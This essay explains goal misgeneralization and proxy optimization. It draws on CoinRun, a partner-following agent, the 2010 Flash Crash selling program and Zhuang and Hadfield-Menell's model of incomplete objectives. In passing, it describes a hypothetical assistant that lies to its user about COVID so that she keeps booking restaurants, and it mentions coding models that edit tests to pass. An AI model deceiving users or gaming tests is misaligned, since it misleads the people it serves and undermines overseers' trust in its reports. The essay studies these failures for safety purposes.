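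Langosco and colleagues set out to produce the failure in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues found a similar one in an agent that another team had trained to learn by watching others. The agent moved through a 3D world with obstacles and had to visit several coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, it was sometimes joined by a scripted bot that always visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the order after the bot disappeared.

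Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the bot anyway, repeatedly lost reward, and scored far lower than an agent that moved at random. The agent's observations included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following and look for the right order itself.

Training never rewarded the act of following itself. But the original training also separately taught the agent to predict its partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn. The agent's developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn when to follow.

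The agent's competence made the result worse. When it skilfully followed the wrong partner, it scored well below zero. When Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down in another test, it got stuck near the top of the map, and an agent that is stuck or moves at random usually scores about 0 or 1 in this game.

### What training puts into an agent

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described this kind of failure before Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it. Its example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent might learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and its behavior would look the same either way until it entered a maze with blue doors and red objects that weren't doors. Researchers disagree about how to describe what the agents in the coin game learned.

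Hubinger and colleagues call a network an *optimizer* if it searches through possible actions or plans and picks the ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. They warn that a trained network may have such an objective, which they call the *mesa-objective*, and that it can differ from the one used in training. They do not claim that every trained network is an optimizer. They point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so.

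The CoinRun experiment shows that an agent's behaviour can aim at something other than the training objective, but it doesn't show that the agent has an inner objective. A network that searched for routes to the right-hand end might behave just like one that had only learned to move right and jump when something was in the way. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate an inner optimizer.

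The researchers propose a test of whether behaviour is directed at a goal at all. It compares the explanation that the agent was heading for a particular place with the explanation that it was following a fixed rule for reacting to whatever was in front of it. They tried the test on made-up paths in a small grid. It gave a 99.99% probability that a path was goal-directed when it led to where the goal used to be, and about 7% when the agent moved mostly at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

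Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that agents do not generally come to seek reward. On this view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A robot rewarded for putting trash in a bin gets better at spotting trash and picking it up, but it would not necessarily press its own reward button if it could. To the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner replies that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal that is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects.

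CoinRun fits this account well, because running right always went along with reward. Another possible explanation is that the agent was seeking reward but was wrong about where it was, and Langosco and colleagues have some evidence on this. PPO trains a second network, called the critic, to predict future reward. Across 950 images, the critic predicted much more reward at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin's visibility made no clear difference. The researchers then changed the game to let the agent pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, leaving behind the place where the critic predicted the most reward.

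This is not conclusive, because an agent trained with PPO does not use the critic to choose its actions. The partner-following agent is stronger evidence for Turner's view, because it kept following its partner even though it could observe that it was losing reward.

The essay's claim covers one family of algorithms, which includes PPO. Some other algorithms are proven to eventually find the policy with the highest reward, but Turner points out that the proofs depend on conditions that do not hold in the real world, such as trying every action. The LessWrong post *when is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The coding models that cheat on tests do not settle the disagreement, because a model that edits a test may be seeking reward or may be repeating the kind of thing that earned reward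 in training.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, attack a more general belief, which they call the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. This is the belief that training produces a model that actually satisfies the objective it was trained on. They split the shortfall into three parts:

- **Approximation error:** the network may be unable to represent the best solution.
- **Estimation error:** the training data are only a limited sample of the situations the model will meet.
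- **Optimization error:** training stops before it finds the best solution available.

None of these can be negative, so the assumption holds only if all three are zero, and in practice none of them is.

CoinRun is a clear case of estimation error. A larger network or a more thorough search would not necessarily have helped, because running right already earned full reward on the training levels. This supports Maier and colleagues' main argument. However, a model that falls short by a tiny, harmless amount also violates the assumption, so we can't tell much from the argument about how often the shortfall is as serious as it was in CoinRun.

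Maier and colleagues also argue that developers need to limit how strongly they optimize general-purpose AI systems, because strong optimization of a flawed objective could lead to a loss of control. The CoinRun results don't support this argument, because the failure went away when the researchers varied the levels without reducing training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues even found that much longer training made the standard method slightly more reliable in one of their mazes.

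### Conditions that training never separated

The researchers knew they were changing the coin's position, and the agent's mistake only lost it points in a game. In an open environment, people may not know which features of training the agent relied on until one of them changes.

Shah and colleagues point out that many things stay fixed during training without anyone choosing them, such as the absence of a major world war or a pandemic. They imagine an assistant trained before COVID-19 to organise a woman's social life. She usually met her friends in restaurants, so the assistant might have learned to book restaurants instead of arranging meetings the way she preferred. The two goals would have produced the same bookings until the pandemic began. In their story, she then asks for a video call, and the assistant tries to get her to eat out by telling her that vaccinated people can't catch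 COVID.

Such changes can add up quickly. Suppose that 20 features stayed fixed in training, and that each has a 1% chance of changing in any month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one changes in a given month is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Over a year it is 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 91%. Most such changes would probably do no harm. Shah and colleagues call for research on what fraction of fixed features cause this kind of failure when they change. They note that many of their own examples were designed to fail, which makes those examples weak evidence of how common the problem is.

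The usual remedy is also harder to apply in an open environment. The designers could easily randomise the coin's position because they knew it mattered and could generate as many levels as they liked. In an open environment, a designer cannot vary a feature that nobody has thought of, and may have no way to simulate, for example, a pandemic's effect on someone's social life.

An agent can also change the conditions itself. Shah and colleagues built a grid game in which an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields that destroy the monsters. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around and shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, that agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes.

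In another of their games, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent learns as it plays, and nobody resets the game. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always brought more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared almost every tree and earned close to nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent cut down the last one and could not recover.

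## A selling program in the stock market crash of 6 May 2010

The tree-cutting agent ruined its own game because the forest responded to how fast it worked. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a much simpler program got into a similar loop in a real market, and people who had nothing to do with it lost money. US share prices dropped within minutes and recovered most of the fall in about half an hour, in what people now call the Flash Crash. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff at two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traced the trigger to a program that a mutual fund company was using to sell stock-index futures. The program followed its instructions exactly, but they did not take price into account.

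### What the program was told to do

A stock-index future is a contract whose value follows an index of share prices. The E-mini, the contract in this case, follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 US companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000 at the time. A company that owns shares can hedge, or protect itself, by selling these contracts, because it gains on them when share prices fall. The fund company wanted to hedge and decided to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion.

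Selling that many contracts at once drives the price down, because only so many people will buy at each price. Large sellers therefore use execution programs, which divide an order into small pieces and release them gradually. This program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. According to the trade publication Financial Planning, such programs can use price, time and volume, but the trader chose one that used volume alone from a pull-down menu.

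The program counts as an agent only in a minimal sense, since it observed one number and acted on it. It had no training, so its goal came entirely from its code and the trader's settings. The trader presumably wanted to complete the hedge at a reasonable price, but the specified objective used volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. That is sensible on most days, because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers, and the program slows down when the market is quiet. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, and then it is a poor measure of how many people want to keep them. The CFTC and SEC staff warned that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb sales, especially when prices are volatile.

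Price was missing from the rule altogether. (An optimizer can push a missing quantity to an extreme, as the mathematical model in the next section shows, but this program wasn't optimizing anything and simply ignored the price.)

The same company had sold a similar number of contracts within the previous year. That time, it combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May, the whole sale took about 20 minutes, a rate of nearly 4,000 contracts a minute compared with roughly 250 the first time. This is the best evidence in the staff report that the choice of rule mattered, although it compares only two days, and the markets were already under stress on 6 May.

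The staff report does not name the seller. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that Reuters identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas fund manager. The firm would not confirm this but acknowledged being one of about 250 active participants in the market.

### How the sales raised their own speed

Some of the program's first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold much for long. For *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, using records that identified each account. They classed 16 of the more than 15,000 accounts that traded as high-frequency traders. Those 16 made up about 34% of the trading volume in the three days before the crash. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, whereas the program had 75,000 to sell.

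The loop then worked as follows:

1. The program sells contracts, and high-frequency traders buy some of them.
2. These traders soon want to reduce their holdings. If few long-term buyers are around, they sell largely to one another.
3. Each resale adds to the trading volume, even though no new long-term buyer has appeared.
4. The program's rule sets its next sales at 9% of this higher volume, so it sells faster.

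An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose other people's ordinary business produces 20,000 contract trades a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands eight times within the same minute, counting the first sale.

| Minute | Volume in the previous minute | Program sells 9% | Volume from those contracts (× 8) | Total volume, with the ordinary 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
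| 1 | 20,000 | 1,800 | 14,400 | 34,400 |
| 2 | 34,400 | 3,096 | 24,768 | 44,768 |
| 3 | 44,768 | 4,029 | 32,233 | 52,233 |
| 4 | 52,233 | 4,701 | 37,608 | 57,608 |

By the fourth minute, the program is selling 2.6 times as fast as in the first, though nobody new has come to buy. If V is the volume in one minute and V′ the volume in the next, the rule gives

V′ = 20,000 + 8 × 0.09 × V

The volume levels off at 20,000 / (1 − 0.72), or about 71,400 contracts a minute, of which the program sells about 6,400. It sells all 75,000 contracts in just under 15 minutes. If each contract went straight to someone who kept it, the program would sell fewer than 2,000 a minute and take about 38 minutes.

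If each contract changed hands more than about 11 times in a minute (1 / 0.09), the volume in this example would keep growing and the program would keep selling faster until it ran out of contracts. With fewer resales, both would level off. The published figures do not directly give the real number of resales, so the example shows that the rule could make the program's selling speed up, but not how much it did so on the day.

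The CFTC and SEC staff found that high-frequency traders passed many contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds before trading stopped, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The staff called this a "hot-potato" effect.

A price limit would have broken the loop. If the trader had set the program to stop selling whenever the price fell 2% below where it started, for example, extra volume could not have kept it selling through the worst of the crash. But the company would then have been left partly unhedged in a falling market, which may be one reason some traders prefer a rule that is sure to complete the sale.

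### From 2:32 to 3:08

The market was already weak that day because of bad economic news from Europe. According to preliminary data in SEC (2010) slides, the E-mini was 1.78% below the previous day's close at 2:00 p.m. New York time. The program started at 2:32. By 2:40 the E-mini was down 4.43%, and at its lowest point, a few minutes later, it was down 9.18%.

| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
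| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they have built up, and the price falls further |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day; the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies, then starts to rise |
| 2:51 | The program sells its last contracts |
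| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to where it was before the drop |

The fall spread from futures to shares because some traders make money from small price differences between the two. When the E-mini became cheap, they bought it and sold either the shares in the index or SPY, a fund that holds all of them and trades like a share. This passed much of the selling on to the stock market. The S&P 500 was down 8.58% at its lowest, and SPY was down 10.12%.

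Individual shares had a second crisis after the futures began to recover. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. When these orders reached the market, few real buyers were left. Some of the remaining offers to buy were *stub quotes*, which dealers post at absurd prices, such as a penny, when they must quote a price but do not want to trade. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 different shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices. Some shares sold for a penny or less, and others for as much as $100,000.

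The SEC's preliminary count was about 7.1 million trades in those 20 minutes, so the extreme ones made up roughly 0.3%. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel them. The exchanges set the 60% threshold after the trades had taken place, and an investor who had sold at 55% below the 2:40 price was stuck with the loss. Market participants complained to the regulators' staff about the way the threshold was set and about not knowing in advance which trades would stand. A trader who fears that an exchange may later cancel a purchase has a good reason not to buy during a crash. Resetting a simulator doesn't cause this problem, because nobody inside it is deciding whether to trade.

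### Five seconds without trades

The exchange's computers paused E-mini trading automatically. CME Group, which runs the exchange, had a safeguard called Stop Logic that checked whether a chain of stop-loss orders was about to push the price more than 6 index points, or about half a percent. In such a chain, each order lowers the price, which sets off the next. When triggered, the safeguard stopped all trades for five seconds, though traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange then matched the waiting orders at a single price, as it does at the start of each day, and ordinary trading resumed.

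CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. The price had been falling steeply and stopped falling once trading resumed, which fits this explanation well. Though too short for a person to think much, five seconds is a long time for a trading program that has been receiving new prices every few milliseconds.

After the pause, the selling program carried on under the same rule. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes or so. Its rate rose from about 2,600 contracts a minute during the fall in price to about 7,000 a minute during the recovery. The program's speed alone cannot explain the crash, because the market absorbed the faster selling once there were enough buyers.

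### The dispute over the cause

CME Group objected to the regulators' account on 1 October 2010, the day it came out. It called the sale a legitimate hedge, carried out normally, and said that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded that day. In the steepest part of the fall, the three and a half minutes before the price hit its low, the fund company made less than 5% of all sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. CME Group also noted that other traders didn't know how large the order was, so its size could not have frightened them.

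The 5% figure is a weaker defence than it seems. The rule set the program's sales at 9% of the previous minute's volume, so its share of current sales fell below 9% whenever trading sped up. If volume doubles in a minute, 9% of the old volume is 4.5% of the new. The figure also understates the effect of a trader who only sells. High-frequency traders made a far larger share of the sales, but they bought almost as much as they sold.

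Kirilenko and colleagues give a better idea of how large the program was relative to the market. Besides the high-frequency traders, they identified a larger group of market makers, who also buy and sell throughout the day without holding many contracts. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days. The program sold nearly six times that many before the pause. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Other traders, many of whom were probably selling shares at the same time, bought most of the difference.

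Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. In a June 2010 survey, cited in slides for an earlier version of Kirilenko and colleagues' study, also called *The Flash Crash*, over 80% of US retail advisers named "overreliance on computer systems and high-frequency trading" as a primary contributor to the day's volatility. The study compared how these traders' holdings moved with the price, second by second, before and during the crash. Its main finding was that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell, although market makers did. The high-frequency traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, as they had on the three previous days.

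The slides' conclusion that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash goes further than the comparison can show. A habit that is harmless in an ordinary market can make a crash worse, and these traders sold about 2,000 contracts just as the price was dropping further. The published paper says it makes no causal claims about holdings and prices. It is also not fully independent support for the regulators' account of the futures market, because CFTC and SEC staff based that account partly on a preliminary version of the same research.

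Another suspected contributor to the crash emerged when the CFTC (2015) charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-mini for more than five years. He had modified an ordinary trading program to place four to six very large sell orders at once, always a few steps above the price at which anyone would buy. The program moved the orders whenever the price moved, to keep them from being filled, and eventually cancelled nearly all of them, a practice called *spoofing*. Other traders saw the orders and expected heavy selling, which pushed the price down and let him profit from the movement. On 6 May, the program ran for more than two hours just before the crash and exerted what the CFTC described as close to $200 million of persistent downward pressure.

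Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. According to CFTC (2016), he also admitted in a proposed settlement that he had manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May. But his share in the crash is not well established. The CFTC alleged only that he contributed to the conditions that led to it. He used the program on over 400 trading days, and almost none of them saw anything like the events of 6 May. The fund company's orders were about 20 times as large by value as his, and it actually sold the contracts.

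Sarao's program had no specification error. It did what he wanted, which was illegal. To the extent that his orders caused the crash, the crash is less an example of a badly written goal than of a person using a program to deceive others.

In response to the charges, CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market had not caused the crash and said that regulators had reached the same conclusion. This is hard to reconcile with the 2010 staff report, which places the sale that triggered the crash in the futures market.

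Academic work since then has added causes without settling how much each one mattered. Kirilenko and colleagues summarise several of these studies:

- Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara found signs of trouble in the hours before the crash. Their measure of "order-flow toxicity", which estimates the risk that a dealer is trading with people who know more, was already abnormally high.
- Menkveld and Yueshen argued that the usual link between the prices of the E-mini and SPY may have broken down. If so, traders who normally bought cheap futures and sold the fund would have become less willing to do so, just when the futures market needed them.
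- Madhavan studied the exchange-traded funds that fell to stub-quote prices and found that their trading was spread across an unusually large number of venues.

Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the program never submitted an order that would execute immediately. On that account, the program always waited for a buyer and so put much less pressure on the price. Menkveld and Yueshen examined the program's trades and found that about half of its sell orders were market orders, which accept the best price available at once. Their finding counts against Nanex's claim, but it also means that the program was not always selling at any price.

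### How much of the harm to charge to the rule

CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", and later evidence supports him. But this does not settle how much harm the faulty rule did.

The selling program probably did not cause the lasting part of the fall. The E-mini ended the day 3.48% below the previous close, which the news from Europe could explain. At its lowest it had been down 9.18%, and it recovered the other 5.7 percentage points that afternoon. Those 5.7 points are a rough upper limit on what the program could have caused, and Sarao, high-frequency traders who sold as the price fell, and buyers who withdrew caused part of them.

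Even if CME Group is right that the market would have fallen sharply without the sale, the rule would still be at fault for making the fall worse. It kept selling when hardly any buyers were left, and nothing in its instructions could make it stop. A person selling by hand would probably have waited after seeing the price drop by several percent in a few minutes. On this view, the regulators were wrong only to call the rule the trigger.

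The fund company's program is harder to blame for the extreme trades in individual shares. Those also required stop-loss orders and stub quotes, which were themselves badly specified. A stop-loss order triggers a sale when the price falls to a set level, but in its simplest form the sale can then happen at any price. People use these orders to avoid large losses, but on 6 May some of the orders caused them. The program helped create the conditions in which thousands of these small errors mattered at once.

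The harm also fell on people who had not chosen the rule. The company completed its hedge and sold more than half of its contracts while the price was recovering. Many of the people who sold shares at absurd prices were small investors who had no involvement with the E-mini. In the boat race, by contrast, the agent's mistake harmed nobody outside the game.

### Limits on price moves

Regulators responded mainly by changing the market's rules. A *circuit breaker* is a rule that stops trading automatically when prices move too far, as Stop Logic did for the E-mini. On 6 May, no such rule covered individual shares across all US markets. According to the staff report, as reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the rule that followed stopped trading in a share for five minutes across those markets if its price changed by 10% within five minutes. The SEC approved it as a trial for shares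 in the S&P 500 on 10 June 2010, and on 10 September extended it to the shares in the Russell 1000, a broader index, and to certain funds. In 2012 the SEC approved a stricter replacement called *limit up–limit down*, which blocks trades outside a band around a share's recent average price and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band.

These rules would not have corrected the selling program, because the 10% breaker applied to individual shares and the E-mini never fell 10% that day. The rules would have prevented most of the trades at a penny, since a share would have stopped trading long before its price fell that far.

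With a circuit breaker, an exchange can stop trading without knowing which program is at fault, or whether any program is. This is an advantage over the remedies for the coin-game agent, which required someone to work out that the coin's position mattered. The danger in markets often comes from how programs interact, which no single designer can see in advance. SEC staff (2020) reported that algorithmic trading has improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse. They also relayed a concern that a failure at one firm could do unexpectedly wide damage because so many complex markets are now connected.

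A pause works only if someone can impose it on everyone. All E-mini trading goes through one exchange, so CME Group could stop it with its own software. Shares trade on many exchanges, and on 6 May some of them could slow down or halt while trading continued elsewhere, so the new rule had to apply to all of them.

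## A mathematical model of an objective that leaves things out

An agent that searches for the best way to raise its objective may, unlike the selling program of 2010, which only ignored the price, score higher by sacrificing whatever the objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled such an agent mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* and proved that, under certain conditions, optimizing any incomplete objective for long enough makes things arbitrarily bad, whatever method the agent uses.

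### The model

The state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each feature that people care about. A person's utility U(s) represents the intended goal and increases with every feature. The features can't all increase without limit, so a cost function C, which also increases with every feature, restricts the world to states with C(s) ≤ 0. Each feature i has a minimum value bᵢ.

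The person can change the world only through the agent, and gives it a proxy P that depends on J of the L features, where J is smaller than L. The agent then changes the world gradually. The model assumes only two things about this process, that every state along the way is possible and that P converges to its highest possible value.

Theorem 1 covers the case where the world settles into a final state s*. Every feature missing from the proxy is then at its floor:

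s*ₖ = bₖ for every feature k that P leaves out

The proof is short. If a missing feature were still above its floor in the final state, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a feature in the proxy. This would raise P, so the state could not have been final. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had described the same effect informally, writing that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Researchers call harm to the missing features a negative side effect.

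Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the person may still end up better off if the missing features matter little, or if the lowest levels those features can reach are acceptable.

### A recommender with four features

The paper's example is a system that chooses what to show people online. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is the sum A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers choose A + B as the proxy because revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

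Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say only that the system starts with high diversity and well-being, as it might if it showed posts in chronological order. Suppose it starts at (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4) and no feature can fall below 0. The agent raises A and B together and lets C and D fall together.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 8 | 19.7 |
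| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout the table. Utility rises with it at first, peaks at 20, and ends well below where it started. Designers who compared the two early on would have concluded that the proxy worked.

The trade gets worse as it continues because each extra point of a feature uses more of the budget than the last. At the start, lowering C from 6.4 to 5.4 frees enough of the budget to raise A from 3 to about 4.6, which is a good exchange. Near the end, lowering C from 1 to 0 raises A only from 7 to 7.07. The agent makes both exchanges because both raise A + B.

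Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it. This is (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), or 1/(2sᵢ) here. At the start, it is about 0.17 for A and B and 0.08 for C and D, so moving resources from C and D to A and B raises utility. At (5, 5, 5, 5), it is 0.1 for all four features, and moving resources between them can't raise utility any further.

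Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of features the designers could have chosen, and utility ended below its starting value each time. But a system that began in a poorer state, at (2, 2, 4, 4) with most of its budget unused, would raise utility from 12 to 14.1.

### More features within reach

An invented extension shows what happens when the same agent can affect more things. Keep the budget of 100 and the floor of 0, but let there be L features. The best possible state gives each of them 10/√L, for a total of 10√L. An agent with J features in its proxy ends with 10/√J on each of those and nothing on the rest, for a total of 10√J. The share of the best possible value that survives is therefore

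10√J / 10√L = √(J/L)

Optimizing a proxy that includes only two features achieves 71% of the highest possible utility when the agent can affect four valued features, and 14% when it can affect 100. If all 100 features start at 1, optimizing the proxy raises it from 2 to 14.1 but lowers utility from 100 to 14.1.

L counts only the features that the agent can affect, so the pipes on the top floor would count for the building manager's agent but not for the thermostat. When someone gives an agent more to act on without changing the objective, L can grow while J stays the same, in which case the same specification error does more harm. The formula's estimate of how much more harm depends on assuming that all 100 features are equally valuable and that the agent can turn any of them into revenue, which is true in few real settings.

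### Lower floors

In the recommender example, no feature can go below zero, so the most the agent can destroy is everything the site had to offer. Theorem 2 concerns features that can fall far below zero. The cost function can't use squares in that case, because −3 and 3 have the same square, but a different example works.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) examines when maximizing a proxy is harmful, using a world with two features, happiness x and beauty y. Utility is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of 6.64. If the proxy is x alone and neither feature can go below 0, the agent ends at about (4.25, 0).

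Suppose the floor for beauty were −100 instead. The agent could raise x only from 4.25 to 4.32, but it would still do so, and utility would end near −96. Lowering the floor further would reduce utility by almost as much, without limit. This world has only two features, so omitting just one from the objective can cause an enormous loss.

Theorem 2 gives the general condition. Take any level of utility u, however low, and consider the states that are both affordable and at least that good:

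{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

This set is defined without the floors. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two conditions are equivalent. The first is that the set is *compact* for every u. The second is that, for every u, every continuous, strictly increasing proxy with J < L features, and every feature k that the proxy leaves out, there is some number B such that optimization eventually brings utility down to u or lower whenever bₖ < B.

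A compact set includes its edges and does not extend to infinity in any direction. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than u. The world of happiness and beauty meets this condition. Neither feature can exceed 4.32, so neither can fall below u − 4.32 without taking the total below u.

Neth also describes a world where the condition fails. A state is possible there if x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Each unit of x that the agent gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, however low x falls. At x = −100 and y = 105, utility is 110. The agent lowers x to its minimum, as Theorem 1 implies, and the person's utility rises. Diminishing returns usually prevent this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the condition holds if each feature's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the feature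 grows, given some technical assumptions about how the constraint and utility add up.

Neth raises two objections to compactness as an account of when proxies fail. First, the condition doesn't guarantee harm, because the theorem only describes what would happen if the floors were low enough. With a floor of 0 and a start at (2, 2), maximizing happiness alone raises utility from 4 to 4.25. Second, compactness rules out any utility function that has a lowest possible value, but proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. For example, squeezing x + y into a scale from 0 to 1 breaks the condition, even though the order of states is unchanged and the agent still goes to the same poor corner.

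Both objections seem right, so the theorem shows that the loss can be unlimited but not whether a particular proxy does harm. That depends on how bad the missing features can get. At worst, a loss of content diversity makes every post on a site the same, which might do its users little harm, whereas the worst outcome for a person's health is much more serious.

Neth suggests starting from a simpler condition called Balance, which requires every best feasible state to have at least one missing feature above its minimum. The recommender meets this condition because its best state has C and D at 5. By Theorem 1, the agent then cannot settle in a best state. This does not show whether utility ends up below its starting level, but the result applies to utility functions that compactness excludes.

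### Leaving other features alone

The paper's first remedy is an agent that keeps every feature missing from the proxy at its starting value. If the proxy gives the right utility whenever those features are unchanged, any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility.

The restriction can also make the agent nearly useless. In the recommender, holding C and D at 6.4 uses about 82 of the 100 units of budget, so A and B can each rise only from 3 to 3.007. The agent misses the improvement from 18.8 to 20 because that required giving up some diversity and well-being. A system that starts with plenty of unused budget would lose much less from the restriction.

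The remedy also requires the agent to know which features to keep unchanged, but the designers left those features out of the objective because they couldn't list or measure them all. Other researchers have tried penalizing any large change to the world, which requires no list, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably.

### Changing the proxy in time

The second remedy is for a person to watch the world and replace the proxy at regular intervals, or switch the agent off. This guarantees nothing by itself, because in the worst case the agent could destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny rise in revenue before the first check. The best guaranteed result therefore comes from switching it off immediately.

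Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is *efficient*, meaning that it lowers a missing feature only as much as raising the proxy requires. They also assume that the person builds the proxy from the J features with the highest current sensitivity. Theorem 3 then guarantees that, close enough to the current state, any rise in the proxy also raises utility. The person can repeat this process until the top J + 1 features are equally sensitive.

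In the recommender, A and B are the right choice until the state reaches (5, 5, 5, 5). Suppose the agent raises each of them by half a point a day. It reaches the best state on day 4, and someone who checks daily can stop it there. Someone who first checks after a week finds utility at 18.6, just below where it began, and after two weeks it is 14.1. The guarantee holds only if the agent changes the state slowly enough for the person to check in time, and only if it does not interfere with the person's ability to change the proxy.

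Combining the two remedies works better than using either alone. In each round, the person puts the most and least sensitive features into the proxy, and the agent keeps all the others fixed. Starting from (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4), the agent could trade C for A in the first round until both are about 5, then do the same with D and B in the second, which reaches the best possible state. In the model, repeating such rounds always leads to the best state, provided that utility is concave and cost is convex.

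The weak point in both versions is that whoever chooses the proxy has to see all L features and know how much each is worth at the moment. The model assumes that people can see everything but can't write it all down. A real designer often leaves out well-being because nobody knows how to measure it, and checking every day won't help with that.

### Stopping before the proxy goes bad

If utility usually rises before it falls, designers might be able to prevent the fall by stopping training in time. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues studied how often this pattern occurs and whether a stopping rule could prevent the fall. They used small simulated environments, including grids, trees and a path along a cliff. In each one, they drew a true reward at random, then mixed it with a second random reward in different proportions to make ten proxies.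 These proxies could give the wrong value to any state, so their errors were not limited to leaving things out.

As the researchers optimized the proxies harder, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That is common enough to worry about, but it is far from the certainty in Theorem 2.

Their stopping rule treats each reward as an arrow and uses the angle between the proxy and the true reward as a measure of error. At 0°, the two rank all policies in the same order. The designers supply an upper limit θ on the angle. Training stops once the gain in proxy reward per unit of change in the policy drops below

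sin θ × (length of the proxy's arrow)

The recommender shows why this works, since its utility is a plain sum and the same geometry applies. The proxy A + B points along (1, 1, 0, 0), with length √2, and utility points along (1, 1, 1, 1), which is 45° away. The threshold is therefore sin 45° × √2 = 1. At the start of the table, each unit of movement raises the proxy by about 1.28. This rate falls steadily and reaches 1 at (5, 5, 5, 5), so the rule stops the agent in the best possible state, where utility is 20. If the designers had guessed an angle of 30°, the agent would have continued to about (6.1, 6.1, 3.5, 3.5), where utility is 19.3.

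In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle θ might start to fall, even though the actual one might have kept rising. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer applies and the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements or from the amount of training data. Both methods require designers to know something about the objective they could not specify.

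### Where the assumptions fail

In the model, features compete, so lowering any one of them always leaves room to raise the others. In practice, features often don't compete this way. For example, a clearer article may please readers and also keep them on the site longer.

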